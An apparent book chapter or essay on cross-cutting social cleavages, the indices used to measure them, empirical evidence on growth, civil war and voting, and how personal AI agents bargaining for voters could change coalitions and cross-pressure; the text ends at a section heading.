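The counts in the table weight both votes equally. If the tax instead matters nine times as much as the ban to every voter, the people who lose on the tax and win on the ban get only a tenth of what they want. In both societies, 60% of the voters then get at least nine-tenths of what they want and 40% get a tenth or less. The second division still cuts across the first, but it does little to make up for losing on the tax. Similarly, getting the school in her part of town would do little to make up for a factory owner's loss of $7,600 a year to a new tax.

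Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle made this objection in 1972. As Gordon and colleagues explain it, overlap can help only if the second division matters politically. If custom treats religion as a private matter, for instance, a church shared by rich and poor makes no political difference.

Dahl had argued in 1966 for a condition that seems to conflict with this one. He thought overlapping divisions could unite people only if they felt some of those divisions less strongly than others. The example suggests why he might be right. Two voters picked at random disagree about at least one measure 73% of the time in the cross-cutting society, but only 57% in the reinforcing one. If any disagreement made people enemies, the cross-cutting society would have more enemies. The two conditions are compatible if the lesser division matters enough to win votes, but not enough to make people hate each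 other. That range is fairly narrow, and agents wouldn't necessarily keep a society within it.

Gordon and colleagues found that changing a question's importance can either increase or decrease the excluded group's discontent. They also question treating disagreement as all or nothing. They place three equal-sized groups on a map with one question on each axis. Group A is at (0, 0), group B at (1, 1) and group C at (−2, 2). The two groups closest to each other govern and choose the policy halfway between them, so A and B choose (½, ½), which is about 2.9 units from C.

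If C moves to (−2, 1), it agrees with B on the vertical question, and its distance from the policy falls to about 2.5. This is the benefit that the theory of cross-cutting cleavages predicts. If C moves to (0, 4) instead, it agrees with A on the horizontal question, which increases the overlap by the same amount, but C is now about 3.5 units from the policy and worse off than at the start. A and B govern without C in all three cases. The example is artificial, since real groups bargain over more than distances, but it shows that overlap does not always get a minority into government or bring policy closer to what the minority wants.

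It also matters whether a single coalition decides both questions or a separate one forms for each. In the model, a single coalition always leaves one group out, and overlap can help that group only by making a later change of partners more likely. With separate coalitions, all three groups may get a say. Agents that joined a different coalition for every question would bring a society closer to this arrangement. Separate coalitions can reduce the discontent of the unhappiest group, but under some conditions they increase it. They can also settle on policies that could be improved for some groups without harming any other, which a single coalition never does in this model.

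Politicians have some control over which divisions matter. In the cross-cutting society, the 60% who want the tax can stay together as long as Sunday trading doesn't become an issue. Their leaders therefore want to keep it off the agenda, and their opponents want to raise it.

American parties did something similar with slavery. After 1828 they argued mainly about protective tariffs and a national bank. Both wings of the Democratic party largely rejected abolition, while the Whigs had members on both sides. In the 1830s, when abolitionists made slavery harder to avoid, southern Whigs joined the Democrats in passing gag rules that stopped the House of Representatives from considering abolitionist petitions. Slavery still became the main division in national politics by 1853–54. The Whigs collapsed and the Republicans replaced them. The divisions no longer cut across one another, and the Civil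 War began in 1861.

This sequence fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that overlapping divisions had kept the peace, since slavery might have led to war however the parties were arranged. Even during the earlier calm, the overlapping divisions among voters did nothing for enslaved people, who had no vote and could not be anyone's ally in Congress.

Politicians can also line up divisions that used to cross. Suppose the parties in the cross-cutting society persuade the 20% of voters who want the tax but not the ban to support both, and the 20% who want the ban but not the tax to oppose both. This produces the reinforcing society. Two-fifths of voters have changed their minds about the ban on Sunday trading, but a poll would still find 60% in favour of it, as before.

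Agents would make it harder for parties to keep a subject off the agenda by staying silent about it, because people who cared about it could find one another without a party's help. Agents would not necessarily stop parties from persuading their supporters to adopt the party's view on every issue. A faithful agent might set aside a view that its principal had only repeated out of party loyalty. But if those voters have sincerely changed their minds about Sunday trading, their agents will act on the new opinions, and the same 55% will win both votes.

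## Measuring how cross-cutting a society is, and what the evidence shows

A researcher cannot tell the cross-cutting society from the reinforcing one using separate polls on the tax and the Sunday trading ban. The researcher has to ask the same people both questions and count how many hold each combination of views. Political scientists have turned such counts into a single number in at least two ways.

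### Two indices

The older index, which Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor devised in 1970, is the share of all pairs of people who are on the same side of exactly one of two cleavages. Two people who both want the tax but disagree about the ban count towards it, but two who agree about both measures, or about neither, do not.

In both societies, the chance that two randomly chosen voters agree about the tax is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and the chance that they agree about the ban is the same. In the reinforcing society, the chance that they agree about both is 0.55² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.35² = 0.43. The chance that they agree only about the tax is therefore 0.09, as is the chance that they agree only about the ban, so the index is 0.18. In the cross-cutting society, the chance that they agree about both is 0.27, and the index is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

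Selway (2011), in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, started from statistical independence. If knowing someone's group on one cleavage tells a researcher nothing about their group on the other, his index is 1. If it tells the researcher everything, the index is 0. The formula is

CC = 1 − √(χ² / (n × m)), with χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Here O is the number of people who belong to a given combination of groups, and E is the number expected if the cleavages were unrelated. The sum runs over all combinations, n is the number of people, and m is one less than the number of groups in whichever cleavage has fewer. Statisticians call the square root Cramér's V.

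If opinions on the two measures were unrelated, 360 of 1,000 voters would want both, 240 only the tax, 240 only the ban, and 160 neither. In the reinforcing society, the counts are 550, 50, 50 and 350. Each differs from the expected count by 190, so χ² is about 627, Cramér's V is 0.79 and the index is 0.21. In the cross-cutting society, each count differs by only 10, so χ² is 1.7 and the index is 0.96.

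Selway's worked example is Switzerland, where a 1996 survey asked 1,088 people about their religion and the language they spoke at home. Protestants outnumbered Catholics by 297 to 209 among German speakers, while Catholics outnumbered Protestants by 200 to 135 among French speakers. Language and religion would have cut across each other fairly well, except that 185 of the 188 Italian speakers were Catholic. The index comes to 0.70.

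### What the indices leave out

Neither index accounts for who wins. The table adds two societies to the familiar pair. One is Miller's extreme case, in which nobody loses both votes. In the other, 90% of voters want each measure, and opinions on the two are unrelated.

| Society | Win both votes | Win one | Win neither | Rae and Taylor's index | Selway's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | 55% | 10% | 35% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
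| Cross-cutting | 35% | 50% | 15% | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Nobody loses twice | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Majorities of 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The society in which nobody loses twice has no permanent losers, but it scores well below the cross-cutting society on both indices. This is because its two divisions are strongly related, and neither formula distinguishes a relation that spreads victories around from one that concentrates them. The society with 90% majorities gets a perfect score on Selway's formula, even though 81% of its voters win both times. Its score on Rae and Taylor's index is lower because that index also depends on the sizes of the groups.

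Real scores can be misleading for similar reasons. In Selway's data, the average score for ethnicity and religion ranges from 0.61 in Eastern Europe to 0.9 in Latin America. He attributes the Latin American figure to the overwhelming strength of Catholicism. The score is high there more because there is almost no religious division than because religion cuts across ethnicity.

Both indices compare only two cleavages at a time, so they could miss large differences between societies. Suppose there are three votes, each with a 60% majority, and opinions on any two of them are unrelated. Selway's index is then 1 for every pair, and any other comparison of two votes at a time would also give the same result for every society that fits this description. In one such society, 12% of voters win all three votes, 72% win exactly two, and 16% lose all three. In another, 28% win all three, 24% win exactly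 two, 48% win only one, and nobody loses all three.

Selway also gives both cleavages equal weight, though he notes that researchers could add weights for political importance. He does not require a group to be organized, but he acknowledges a stricter definition by Kevin Deegan-Krause, under which a division is a full cleavage only if the groups also have shared attitudes and some organization. The choice of definition matters more in a society with personal agents, because agents could make organizing easier and so turn many divisions that exist only in census tables into cleavages in the stricter sense.

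The same cultural division can matter more in one country's politics than in another's. The Chewa and Tumbuka peoples live on both sides of the border between Zambia and Malawi, which colonial administrators drew without regard to who lived where. In *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference* (2004), Posner found that the cultural differences between the two peoples are the same in both countries, but that Chewas and Tumbukas in Malawi were more likely than those in Zambia to object to marrying into the other group or voting for its members. Posner attributes this to the size of each group relative to the country. Malawi is small enough for either group to be a useful base of support in national politics. Neither group is large enough for that in Zambia, so politicians there appeal to both together as people of the Eastern region.

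Dunning (2008), in *Natural and Field Experiments*, asks which feature of living in Zambia rather than Malawi causes the difference in attitudes. Posner offers evidence against two alternatives, electoral rules and the influence of missionaries, but the two countries differ in many other ways. If Posner is right about group size, agents could change which divisions matter. A group too small for politicians to court today might be worth courting if agents could assemble a majority from dozens of such groups without effort. An index based on the divisions that matter now would not predict this change.

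### Economic growth and civil war

Selway computed his index for various pairs from five cleavages: race, language or ethnicity, religion, region and income. The data come from nine sets of opinion surveys and span 128 countries. They cover Europe and Latin America well but include only seven of the 20 countries in West Africa.

He then used the scores to explain economic growth between 1972 and 2003. In a regression on 96 countries, controlling for investment, literacy, war and other influences, a score of 1 rather than 0 on the index for language and religion was associated with 2.9 percentage points more growth per person a year. Myanmar scored 0.32 and grew by an average of 3.8% a year. Taken literally, the estimate implies that Myanmar would have grown about a third faster with the average score of 0.76.

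The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.39 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 5.6 points. For three of Selway's other four pairs of cleavages, the estimate was negative but not statistically significant. Rae and Taylor's index gave almost the reverse pattern, with a negative, non-significant estimate for language and religion and positive, significant estimates for the other four pairs. Perhaps the two indices capture different features of a society that both matter for growth, but Selway asks for better theory before anyone draws firm conclusions.

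He also tested whether ethnic diversity is less harmful when language and religion cut across each other. Countries with many ethnic groups grew more slowly on average, but this effect was not significant where language and religion cut across each other strongly. It was also not significant where they hardly did, which the theory doesn't predict.

Civil war bears more directly on whether groups can live together. In *Cross-Cuttingness, Cleavage Structures and Civil War Onset* (2010), Selway found that the overlap of ethnicity and religion helped predict the outbreak of civil war, but that its importance depended on ethnic fractionalization, a measure of the number and relative size of a country's ethnic groups. He concedes that in a country such as Malaysia, where ethnicity and religion seem almost inseparable, it is unclear whether a score for their overlap means anything.

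*Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War* (Gubler and Selway, 2012) reports the largest effect. Using data from over 100 countries, it estimates that civil war was on average nearly twelve times less likely to break out where class, region and religion cut across ethnicity. A ratio this large needs careful interpretation because new civil wars are rare. Selway counted 99 outbreaks worldwide between 1946 and 2008, about three every two years, and had survey data for only 70 of them.

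Gubler and Selway argue that cross-cutting cleavages make a rebel leader's task harder. Where an ethnic group is spread across classes, regions and religions, fewer potential fighters identify with a nationalist cause, the leader has less social control over them, and members of the group communicate less with one another. AI agents could easily restore the communication. They might also replace some of the social control if they could hold people to a promise to fight, or at least to pay. But they would not make a prosperous Catholic in the capital care more about the nationalist cause of poor Protestants in the hills who speak her language. If Gubler and Selway are right about the mechanism, some of the protection they measured comes from obstacles to organizing, but how much is unknown.

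Cross-cutting divisions might also redirect conflict without reducing it. Siroky and Hechter, in *Ethnicity, class, and civil war*, argue that where incomes differ greatly between ethnic groups but little within them, people unite and fight along ethnic lines. Where inequality is mostly within ethnic groups, they are more likely to do so along class lines. Their data, also from over 100 countries, support this. A country whose ethnic groups each contain rich and poor would score well on an index for ethnicity and income, but its poor could still form a majority against its rich, the kind of majority Madison feared most when he wrote about debts and property.

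### Surnames and votes in Mali

These comparisons are all between countries that differ in many ways. An experiment in Mali came closer to isolating the effect of a single cross-cutting tie. Mali has many ethnic groups, but its parties do not form along ethnic lines, and ethnicity does not predict votes well. One possible reason is cousinage, an old system of alliances between families with particular surnames. Two strangers called Keita and Coulibaly are "joking cousins" and may start teasing each other as soon as they learn each other's names. They belong to different ethnic groups, the Malinké and the Bambara, but such alliances also exist within ethnic groups.

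Dunning described the design before the results were in. He and Lauren Harrison filmed two actors giving the same typical campaign speech. They then went from door to door in Bamako, the capital, showed people one of the recordings and asked them to rate the speech and the politician. Only the politician's surname varied, and the researchers assigned it at random. For a participant named Keita, it could be one of these:

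- Konaté, a cousin from the same ethnic group
- Diané, from the same group but not a cousin
- Coulibaly, a cousin from another group
- Diallo, from another group and not a cousin

Other participants heard no surname or heard their own, which helped separate the effect of an alliance from a liking for one's own name.

Dunning and Harrison found it harder than they expected to compile a list of allied surnames for more than 200 families. In early trials, participants could tell a politician's ethnic group from his surname 75% of the time, but they often failed to recognize a cousin or mistook someone else for one. Even experts disagree about some alliances. The researchers therefore limited the list to alliances that nearly everyone recognizes.

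Dunning and Harrison predicted that people would prefer a cousin from another ethnic group to a non-cousin from that group. In *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Voting* (2010), they concluded that cousinage helps explain why ethnicity matters so little in Malian elections. In an earlier version (2009), they reported that cousinage and shared ethnicity each made a politician's promises more credible, and that neither became the dominant basis for voting because each cut across the other.

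Random assignment makes this experiment the best evidence that a cross-cutting tie can cause a change in political judgement. But the participants were not a random sample of the city, and too few of them were women. They also judged a stranger on a screen, whereas voters in a real election have parties, records and favours to consider.

The credibility explanation is especially interesting for a society of agents. If a Malian voter prefers a cousin because she trusts his promises, then binding politicians to their word would make a stranger's promises just as credible. Ethnicity would then influence voters less, and so would the tie between cousins that offsets it.

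Robertson and Pop-Eleches (2011), in *Cross-cutting Cleavages and Ethnic Conflict*, used survey experiments in Kyrgyzstan to argue that cross-cutting ties alone are not enough to produce cooperation between ethnic groups, and that much depends on the details of the cleavages.

### Alignment in the United States

In the United States, researchers have been more concerned with the loss of overlap. In a 2020 article, the sociologist Daniel DellaPosta examined 44 years of answers to the General Social Survey, a national survey of American attitudes. He treated opinions as a network, linking two opinions if people who held one tended to hold the other. Over time, opinions that had cut across the main clusters joined them, so each cluster covered more subjects. The growing importance of party and ideology explained only part of the change.

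The political scientist Lilliana Mason, who has studied identities rather than opinions, argues that Americans' party loyalties have come to coincide with their race, religion and ideology. She argues that people whose identities line up this way are more hostile to the other party, even when they disagree with it no more about policy than other people do.

DellaPosta's findings concern who agrees with whom, and a faithful agent would carry those alignments into its bargaining. Mason's findings concern feelings, which an agent might or might not act on, depending on what its principal wants. Polls on single questions could miss both kinds of change. They would also miss the change when parties in the cross-cutting society persuade voters to adopt the party line, although Selway's index would fall from 0.96 to 0.21.

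### Conflict can align divisions

The usual interpretation of the evidence from many countries is that cross-cutting divisions prevent conflict, but conflict can also make divisions less cross-cutting. Suppose 1,000 people belong to two ethnic groups and live in two regions, with 250 people in each combination. Selway's index is 1. A war breaks out for some unrelated reason, and in each region four-fifths of a different group flee to the other region, where their group is safer. Each region now has 450 people from one group and 50 from the other, and the index is 0.2. A survey taken after the war would find a low index and a recent war, as the theory predicts, even though the war caused the low index.

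This is a serious problem for Selway's data because the surveys he gives dates for were carried out between 1983 and 2005, while his growth figures start in 1972 and his count of civil wars starts in 1946. Many of the scores therefore describe societies that war and politics had already shaped.

In partial defence, Selway notes that scores hardly changed over time in most countries with more than one survey. He also thinks people seldom change their religion or ethnicity, especially when they are fighting over it. His defence is reasonable for religion and ethnicity, though surveys a few years apart cannot rule out changes in the decades before. It is much less convincing for region and class, because wars drive people from their homes and victors take the property of the defeated. Gubler and Selway's twelvefold difference involves both region and class, so the objection applies more strongly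 to it than to the results for religion alone.

A government that favours one group can also cause both the alignment and the war. Østby's *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict* (2008) suggests that inequalities that coincide with divisions of identity increase both a group's grievances and its cohesion. If a government creates such an inequality by keeping the best jobs and land for its supporters, people might rebel against the discrimination however their other divisions overlapped, and a low index would be partly a result of bad government.

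Wars also affect the sample, because pollsters avoid dangerous places. Of the 61 countries that had a civil or ethnic war between 1946 and 2008, only 37 are in Selway's data. He believes surveys from earlier years reduce this problem in his study of civil war. Leaving out the other 24 could make overlap look more or less protective than it is, depending on how their divisions were arranged.

The Mali experiment avoids most of these difficulties because the researchers chose the surnames at random and the alliances are far older than the country's elections. But it tests only how one tie affects a voter's opinion of a candidate. The comparisons between countries cover whole societies, but they cannot establish whether the cross-cutting ties or the lack of conflict came first. It is plausible that cross-cutting ties make conflict less likely, but the exact figures deserve little confidence.

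### Peace without turnover

Even if overlap does keep the peace, a peaceful country can still have a lasting dominant coalition. The same people can lose every vote for decades without violence, and none of the regressions on growth or civil war would show this.

Reinforcing divisions produce a permanent majority only if one side is clearly larger. Americans' opinions and identities line up more closely than they used to, yet the presidency changed parties in 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025. When two blocs are nearly equal, a small swing in votes or a difference in turnout can change which one governs. Such a society may still be angry and badly governed.

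To study lasting coalitions, researchers would have to follow the same people, or at least the same groups, through many decisions and record how often each wins. Legislatures publish how each representative voted, but the secret ballot makes a similar record almost impossible to compile for ordinary citizens. Researchers have therefore used outcomes they could observe, such as wars and growth rates.

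### What to record about coalitions of agents

In a society of agents, an index based on class, religion or region could be badly misleading. In the version of the town with cross-cutting cleavages, where people live is unrelated to whether they have a tie to the factory, so Selway's index is exactly 1. Suppose that about half of each of the town's four groups, 501 people in all, join the ten-year pact. The other 499 lose every time, but the index is still 1 because the pact doesn't change where people live or whether they have a tie to the factory.

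The basic record would therefore have to list, for every public decision, which side each person was on and whether that side won. Researchers could then compare the results with chance. If ten votes each have a 60% majority and are unrelated, 4.6% of people will win at least nine of them, and about 0.2% will lose at least nine. If more than half the population wins nine or more, and the same people win in the next ten votes, a dominant coalition probably exists, whatever its members have in common. The comparison has to allow for the size of the majorities, because with 90% majorities, 74% of people would win at least nine votes out of ten by chance alone.

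Votes alone would not be enough to show who won, because agents trade them. A resident who dislikes the new school may support it in return for help with the tax, and a simple count would record two wins for her. The record would also need her view of each measure before the bargaining began and an estimate of how much each one mattered to her.

The record would also have to include any agreements between agents, listing who belongs to each one, when it started, how long it lasts and whether members can leave. Two towns could have identical results for a year, one because its residents happened to agree and the other because 501 of them had signed a pact. Only the second town's results would be likely to continue after opinions changed. The record should also include proposals that agents dropped before a vote, since a dominant coalition may rarely need to vote down proposals if its opponents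 drop the ones they know will lose.

Publishing such a record would be dangerous because members of the pact could check how their partners voted. An electoral authority might keep the data confidential and publish only the number of people who win or lose nearly everything. Privately surveying a random sample of residents about their views and votes would be cheaper, but members of a secret pact would have a reason to lie.

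## Cross-pressure and moderation when an agent does the choosing

People are under cross-pressure when their group memberships or interests pull them towards opposite sides. A standard example in early American voting research was a Catholic businessman, whose fellow Catholics leaned towards the Democrats and whose business acquaintances leaned towards the Republicans. Cross-cutting divisions put many people in this position. Some of the restraint on majorities depends on these people hesitating or asking for milder measures, which a personal AI agent acting for them might not do.

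### What cross-pressure does to voters

Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. They concluded in *The People's Choice* (1944) that conflicting pressures, whatever their source, made people decide later how to vote. In *The American Voter* (1960), Angus Campbell and colleagues added that people with conflicting attitudes voted with less enthusiasm and were somewhat less likely to vote at all.

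By the late 1970s political scientists had largely abandoned the idea that cross-pressure makes people less likely to vote, as Mutz (2002) recounts in *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation*. Pool, Abelson and Popkin found no such effect in data on the 1960 election. Horan reanalysed surveys from 1948 and 1956, and concluded in 1971 that earlier researchers had mistaken the direct effects of social position for cross-pressure. If two groups each vote less than average for separate reasons, people who belong to both may vote even less without feeling any conflict between the two memberships.

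Mutz thought earlier researchers were wrong to infer cross-pressure from social categories, because a Catholic businessman may have no Democratic friends, or may never talk politics with those he has. She used a national telephone survey from the weeks before the 1996 election, in which 780 people named more than 1,700 partners they discussed politics with, up to three each. They answered five questions about how much each partner disagreed with them, and Mutz gave more weight to the partners they talked politics with more often. She also used a 1992 survey that covered more kinds of participation.

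People who heard more disagreement were less likely to vote, took part in fewer campaign activities and chose a presidential candidate later, even after Mutz controlled for political interest and strength of party loyalty. She could not rule out other causes, because the surveys did not follow people over time. Some other researchers find that talking to opponents increases political knowledge and therefore participation, while others find that strong disagreement with close friends or relatives discourages participation.

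*The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* (Mutz, 2025) repeated the 1996 questions before the 2020 election. Americans named an average of 2.01 people with whom they discussed politics, up from 1.66, and almost all of the increase came from people who agreed with them. The number of opponents hardly changed, yet political tolerance, the willingness to uphold the civil liberties of groups one dislikes, fell by about 9%. When Mutz counted allies and opponents separately, people with more allies participated more and were less tolerant, while the number of opponents mattered much less. She now considers her earlier emphasis on opponents misplaced. She also notes that intolerant people may seek out people who agree with them.

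Most of this evidence concerns withdrawal rather than moderation. In the cross-cutting society described earlier, 35% of voters want both the tax and the Sunday trading ban, and half want only one of them. If that half stayed home, 70% of the remaining voters would want both measures, and the same people would win both votes. Cross-pressured people restrain a majority only if they leave it in large enough numbers, vote against it, or make its leaders change their plans to keep them.

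### Four routes from cross-pressure to moderation

Cross-pressure could make people more moderate through discomfort, limited attention, social ties to the other side, or a real conflict of interests. Agents would affect each of these differently, but most data on voters don't separate them. In *Cross Pressure Scores*, Brader, Tucker and Therriault (2014) combine a person's many group memberships into one measure of how far those memberships pull the person towards different parties. Their scores correlate with political engagement and participation much as earlier theories predict. They designed the measure to cover cross-pressure however a person experiences it. This makes it convenient for comparing countries, but we cannot use it to tell which of the four would still have an effect if an agent took over the bargaining.

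Discomfort is the most obviously human of the four. A study described on The Society Pages, a social science website, found that people who feel an equal threat to two of their identities lose any strong preference between the policies at issue. Mutz measured this kind of ambivalence towards two candidates with the formula

A = (|5 − a| + |5 − b|) / 2 − |a − b|,

where *a* and *b* are a voter's ratings of the candidates and 5 is neutral. Someone who gives both candidates a 9 scores 4, someone who gives both a 5 scores 0, and someone who gives one a 9 and the other a 1 scores −4. The formula therefore separates people with strong feelings on both sides from people who don't care.

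An agent need not feel any discomfort whether its principal is indifferent or ambivalent, but a loyal agent should treat the two cases differently. An indifferent principal loses little if her agent trades away her support. An ambivalent principal has a lot at stake on both sides, so the agent should probably ask her before committing her to anything. Asking her restores some of the hesitation that delegating the choice removed.

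Limited attention can make someone put off a decision, because working out where her interests lie takes effort. An agent would remove this restraint, since it can follow every issue. But limited attention can also weaken restraint, because people who pay little attention may not notice that they are cross-pressured.

Before the 2015 election for governor of Kentucky, Endres and Panagopoulos (2019, *Cross-Pressure and Voting Behavior*) identified 3,174 party supporters who agreed with the opposing candidate, rather than their own, about whether to keep the state's health insurance exchange. They told a random portion of these people, by telephone or postcard, where both candidates stood. The telephone message increased the share who intended to vote for the other party by 7.8 percentage points. After the election, though, the difference in how people said they had voted was only 2.5 points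 and not statistically significant.

Official records suggest that the message also kept some people from voting, but this evidence is weaker. Turnout fell by 2.8 points in the full telephone sample, which could easily be chance. It fell by 8.1 points among people whose age and sex matched the voter file, but Endres and Panagopoulos had not planned that analysis. If a single message has even a temporary effect, an agent that reminded its principal of every such conflict might well have a lasting one. Closer attention to such conflicts could therefore increase cross-pressure, at least in elections where people must choose between whole candidates.

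Social ties may explain most of the effect of disagreement on political participation that Mutz found in 2002. Controlling for ambivalence usually reduced the effect only slightly, and the effect was concentrated among people who dislike face-to-face arguments. Intention to vote was the one outcome for which she could include both explanations, and together they accounted for almost all of the effect. Mutz concluded that people withdraw mainly to avoid endangering their relationships. This applied even to voting, which is private, perhaps because colleagues who ask whether someone voted usually go on to ask for whom.

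Concern for a friend and fear of an argument may lead to the same restraint, but delegating the choice to an agent weakens only the restraint that comes from fear of an argument. In the town with the factory, the proposed tax would save a resident $400 a year and cost each owner $7,600. Suppose her brother is one of the owners. If she counts each dollar he loses as a loss of ten cents to herself, his loss counts as $760 to her, which is more than she would save, so a loyal agent will oppose the tax. If she doesn't mind his loss but would pay $500 to avoid a quarrel with him, she has reason not to support the tax openly, but her agent can support it confidentially without causing a quarrel.

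Finally, cross-pressure can produce moderation without feelings or ignorance. When a measure helps a person in one way and harms her in another, a mild version may be best for her, and an agent that calculates perfectly will then ask for it.

### A tenant who owns shares in property firms

Another invented town has 1,000 voters: 450 tenants without shares in the local property firms, 400 homeowners with shares, and 150 tenants with shares. One of the 150 pays $18,000 a year in rent. A cut in rents would save her money but reduce the value of her shares. Deep cuts would hurt the shares disproportionately because the firms would struggle to repay their loans.

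| Cut in rents | Saved on rent per year | Lost on shares per year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $900 | $225 | $675 |
| 10% | $1,800 | $900 | $900 |
| 15% | $2,700 | $2,025 | $675 |
| 20% | $3,600 | $3,600 | $0 |

She wants a 10% cut, and for simplicity the other 149 are in the same position. The tenants without shares want 20%, the largest cut on offer, and the homeowners want none. The town is also considering a tax on the property firms that would fund a payment of $150 a year to every voter. Through their shares, the tax would cost each homeowner $300 and each of the 150 tenants who own shares $200. She would lose $50 overall, which puts her interests closer to the homeowners' on the tax, although they are closer to the other tenants' on rent.

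If coalitions let members join other coalitions, her agent can join one for a 10% cut and another against the tax. A 10% cut beats no cut by 600 votes to 400, and beats a 20% cut by 550 to 450. The tax fails by 550 to 450. The 150 get what they want on both questions because neither of the larger groups can win without them.

Now suppose that every coalition requires its members to vote with it on everything and to join no other. The tenants' bloc offers a 15% cut together with the tax, and the homeowners' bloc offers neither. The tenant gains $675 from the cut and loses $50 from the tax, so her agent joins the tenants' bloc, and the agents of the other 149 do too. The same 600 people then win both votes. The membership rule has turned a cross-cutting division into a reinforcing one without changing anyone's interests.

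| What the 150 do | Rent | Tax | Result for each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join a separate coalition on each question | 10% cut | Fails | +$900 |
| Join the tenants' exclusive bloc | 15% cut | Passes | +$625 |
| Stay at home | 20% cut | Passes | −$50 |

Exclusive loyalty would do less harm if the blocs competed for members. The homeowners could offer a 5% cut without the tax, which is worth $675 to each of the 150. The tenants would then have to improve their terms, and the bidding could continue until one bloc offered a 10% cut and no tax. With perfect coordination, the 150 could therefore do as well under exclusive membership as under separate coalitions, but only on questions they settle before joining. If they join the tenants' bloc and it decides later questions by an internal vote, the 450 tenants without shares can outvote them inside the bloc. The bloc can then outvote everyone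 else, so 45% of the town governs all of it.

Human organizations already struggle with members who agree with them on only some questions. *Civic Organizations and the Political Participation of Cross-Pressured Americans* is about one such case, the American labour movement. In 2018 the Supreme Court's Janus decision let all public-sector employees benefit from a union without paying dues, and conservative organizations have used the decision to persuade members to leave. A worker who likes her union's wage bargaining but not its politics can now leave easily, but doing so withdraws her dues from both. An agent could support the union on wages and oppose it on other questions, if the union allowed that.

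An agent cannot unbundle every decision this way. The tenant has one vote for governor, however many coalitions her agent has joined, and the winner will decide on both rents and taxes. Unless voters decide each question directly, she still has to choose between candidates she only partly agrees with.

### Better representation or lost hesitation?

The case for agents is that people with mixed interests are poorly represented when they hesitate. When the 150 stay at home, the 450 tenants without shares outnumber the 400 homeowners and win both votes. The 150 end up $50 worse off, and the homeowners lose allies who could have protected them. The 150 don't have to be an unusually large group for this to matter. The Voter Study Group, an American research project, classifies just over a quarter of the US electorate as cross-pressured on two broad dimensions of opinion.

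Agents might also ease the conflict Mutz sees between two democratic ideals, participation and tolerance. People surrounded by allies participate more, while people in politically mixed company are more tolerant. If an agent does the organizing, its principal could keep her politically mixed friends and still have influence. However, agents that find allies might also introduce their principals to one another, which would add like-minded contacts. Such contacts also increased as tolerance declined between 1996 and 2020. The effect on tolerance depends largely on whether the allies meet in person or only their agents do.

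The opposite argument is that some majorities fail only because their own members hesitate. Suppose that 550 of the town's voters are tenants without shares, 50 are tenants with shares and 400 are homeowners. The tax now passes by 550 votes to 450, so conflicting interests alone can't stop it. But it fails by one vote if 101 supporters stay at home because they have friends among the homeowners or doubt that the tax is fair. A loyal agent should take sincere doubts about fairness into account, but it might still restore the votes of those who only wanted to avoid an argument, which could be enough to pass the tax.

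Hesitation therefore protects a minority when it reduces the majority's votes, and harms the minority when it keeps potential allies away. Cross-pressured people can be on either side, so we can't tell from the turnout studies which effect is larger. The better reason for optimism about agents is that restraint based on people's real interests would remain when agents do the choosing, provided that people with mixed interests have the deciding votes and can form coalitions with others. Where one group already has a majority, agents could weaken some existing restraint without replacing it.

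### Simulated actors that stayed on their own side

Agents that are free to join several coalitions will not necessarily join any that cross a political divide. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulating the effects of government policies, used language models to play 13 actors affected by the 2022 American controls on exporting advanced chips to China. The actors included both governments, chipmakers and AI laboratories on both sides, and outside parties such as the European Union and India. Each agent worked from a record of its actor's past behaviour, aims and limits.

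The agents first argued for ten rounds, changing position only once in 370 opportunities with one model and 13 times in 390 with another. Economic interest cut across nationality on the question of chip exports. Commercial actors on both sides wanted looser limits, while the two American political actors wanted to extend the controls.

Le and colleagues then let the agents propose joint projects to named partners, who could accept, refuse or make a counter-offer. Over six rounds they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. One group planned a Western supply of chips and the other planned Chinese self-reliance. Since each coalition had at least two members, the 13 agents averaged more than eleven memberships each. They could easily have joined coalitions both at home and across the divide, but the firms' shared interests led to no joint commitments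 between the two countries.

When Le and colleagues told each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions crossed the line. The deals included a verified class of less powerful chips that firms could sell legally, and a truce in which China would stop retaliating in return for market access. They describe the contrast as a property of the instruction rather than an emergent finding, although elsewhere they say that the agents prefer not to cross the line. The explanation based on the instruction is better supported, because the results depend strongly on what the agents are told to do.

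This test provides very little evidence about agents that serve individual people. Governments and large firms have official positions, long public records and legal duties that a tenant lacks. No real principal could correct an agent that misunderstood her interests, and nothing bound the agents to their agreements. The material the agents received also included the division between the two countries, and the export controls themselves restricted what American firms could do with Chinese partners. A closer test would give agents principals with conflicting memberships in an invented society and vary only whether coalitions demanded exclusive loyalty. Invented groups would also prevent the models from repeating what they learned about real rivalries.

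## Would agents with fine-grained preferences add dimensions to politics?

The coalitions in that simulation divided the actors along a single line, between the American and Chinese sides. Political dimensionality is the number of independent lines of disagreement needed to describe people's political positions. With more such lines, it is easier for a different majority to form on each question. Personal agents could record far more about what their principals want than a ballot does. Whether this would add dimensions to politics depends on how accurately the agents know their principals and on whether anyone fights over the disagreements they record.

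### Preferences, conflict and coalitions

Suppose the residents of a town have views on five yes-or-no questions: a tax, a school, Sunday trading, night-time noise and a bus lane. A resident's view on one question doesn't predict her views on the others, so the residents' preferences have five dimensions. Two parties run for the council, one promising yes on every question and the other promising no, so the organized conflict has one dimension. After the election, councillors could vote with their party every time or find different partners for each question, so their coalitions could have anywhere from one to five dimensions.

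Polls measure preferences, party programmes show organized conflict, and voting records show coalitions. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal mapped recorded votes in the US Congress since 1789 and found that a single dimension accounts for most of them. A second dimension mattered mainly when slavery or civil rights split the parties. Their result concerns coalitions among politicians, and ordinary Americans could have disagreed about many more issues than Congress ever voted on.

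### Why conflict usually has few dimensions

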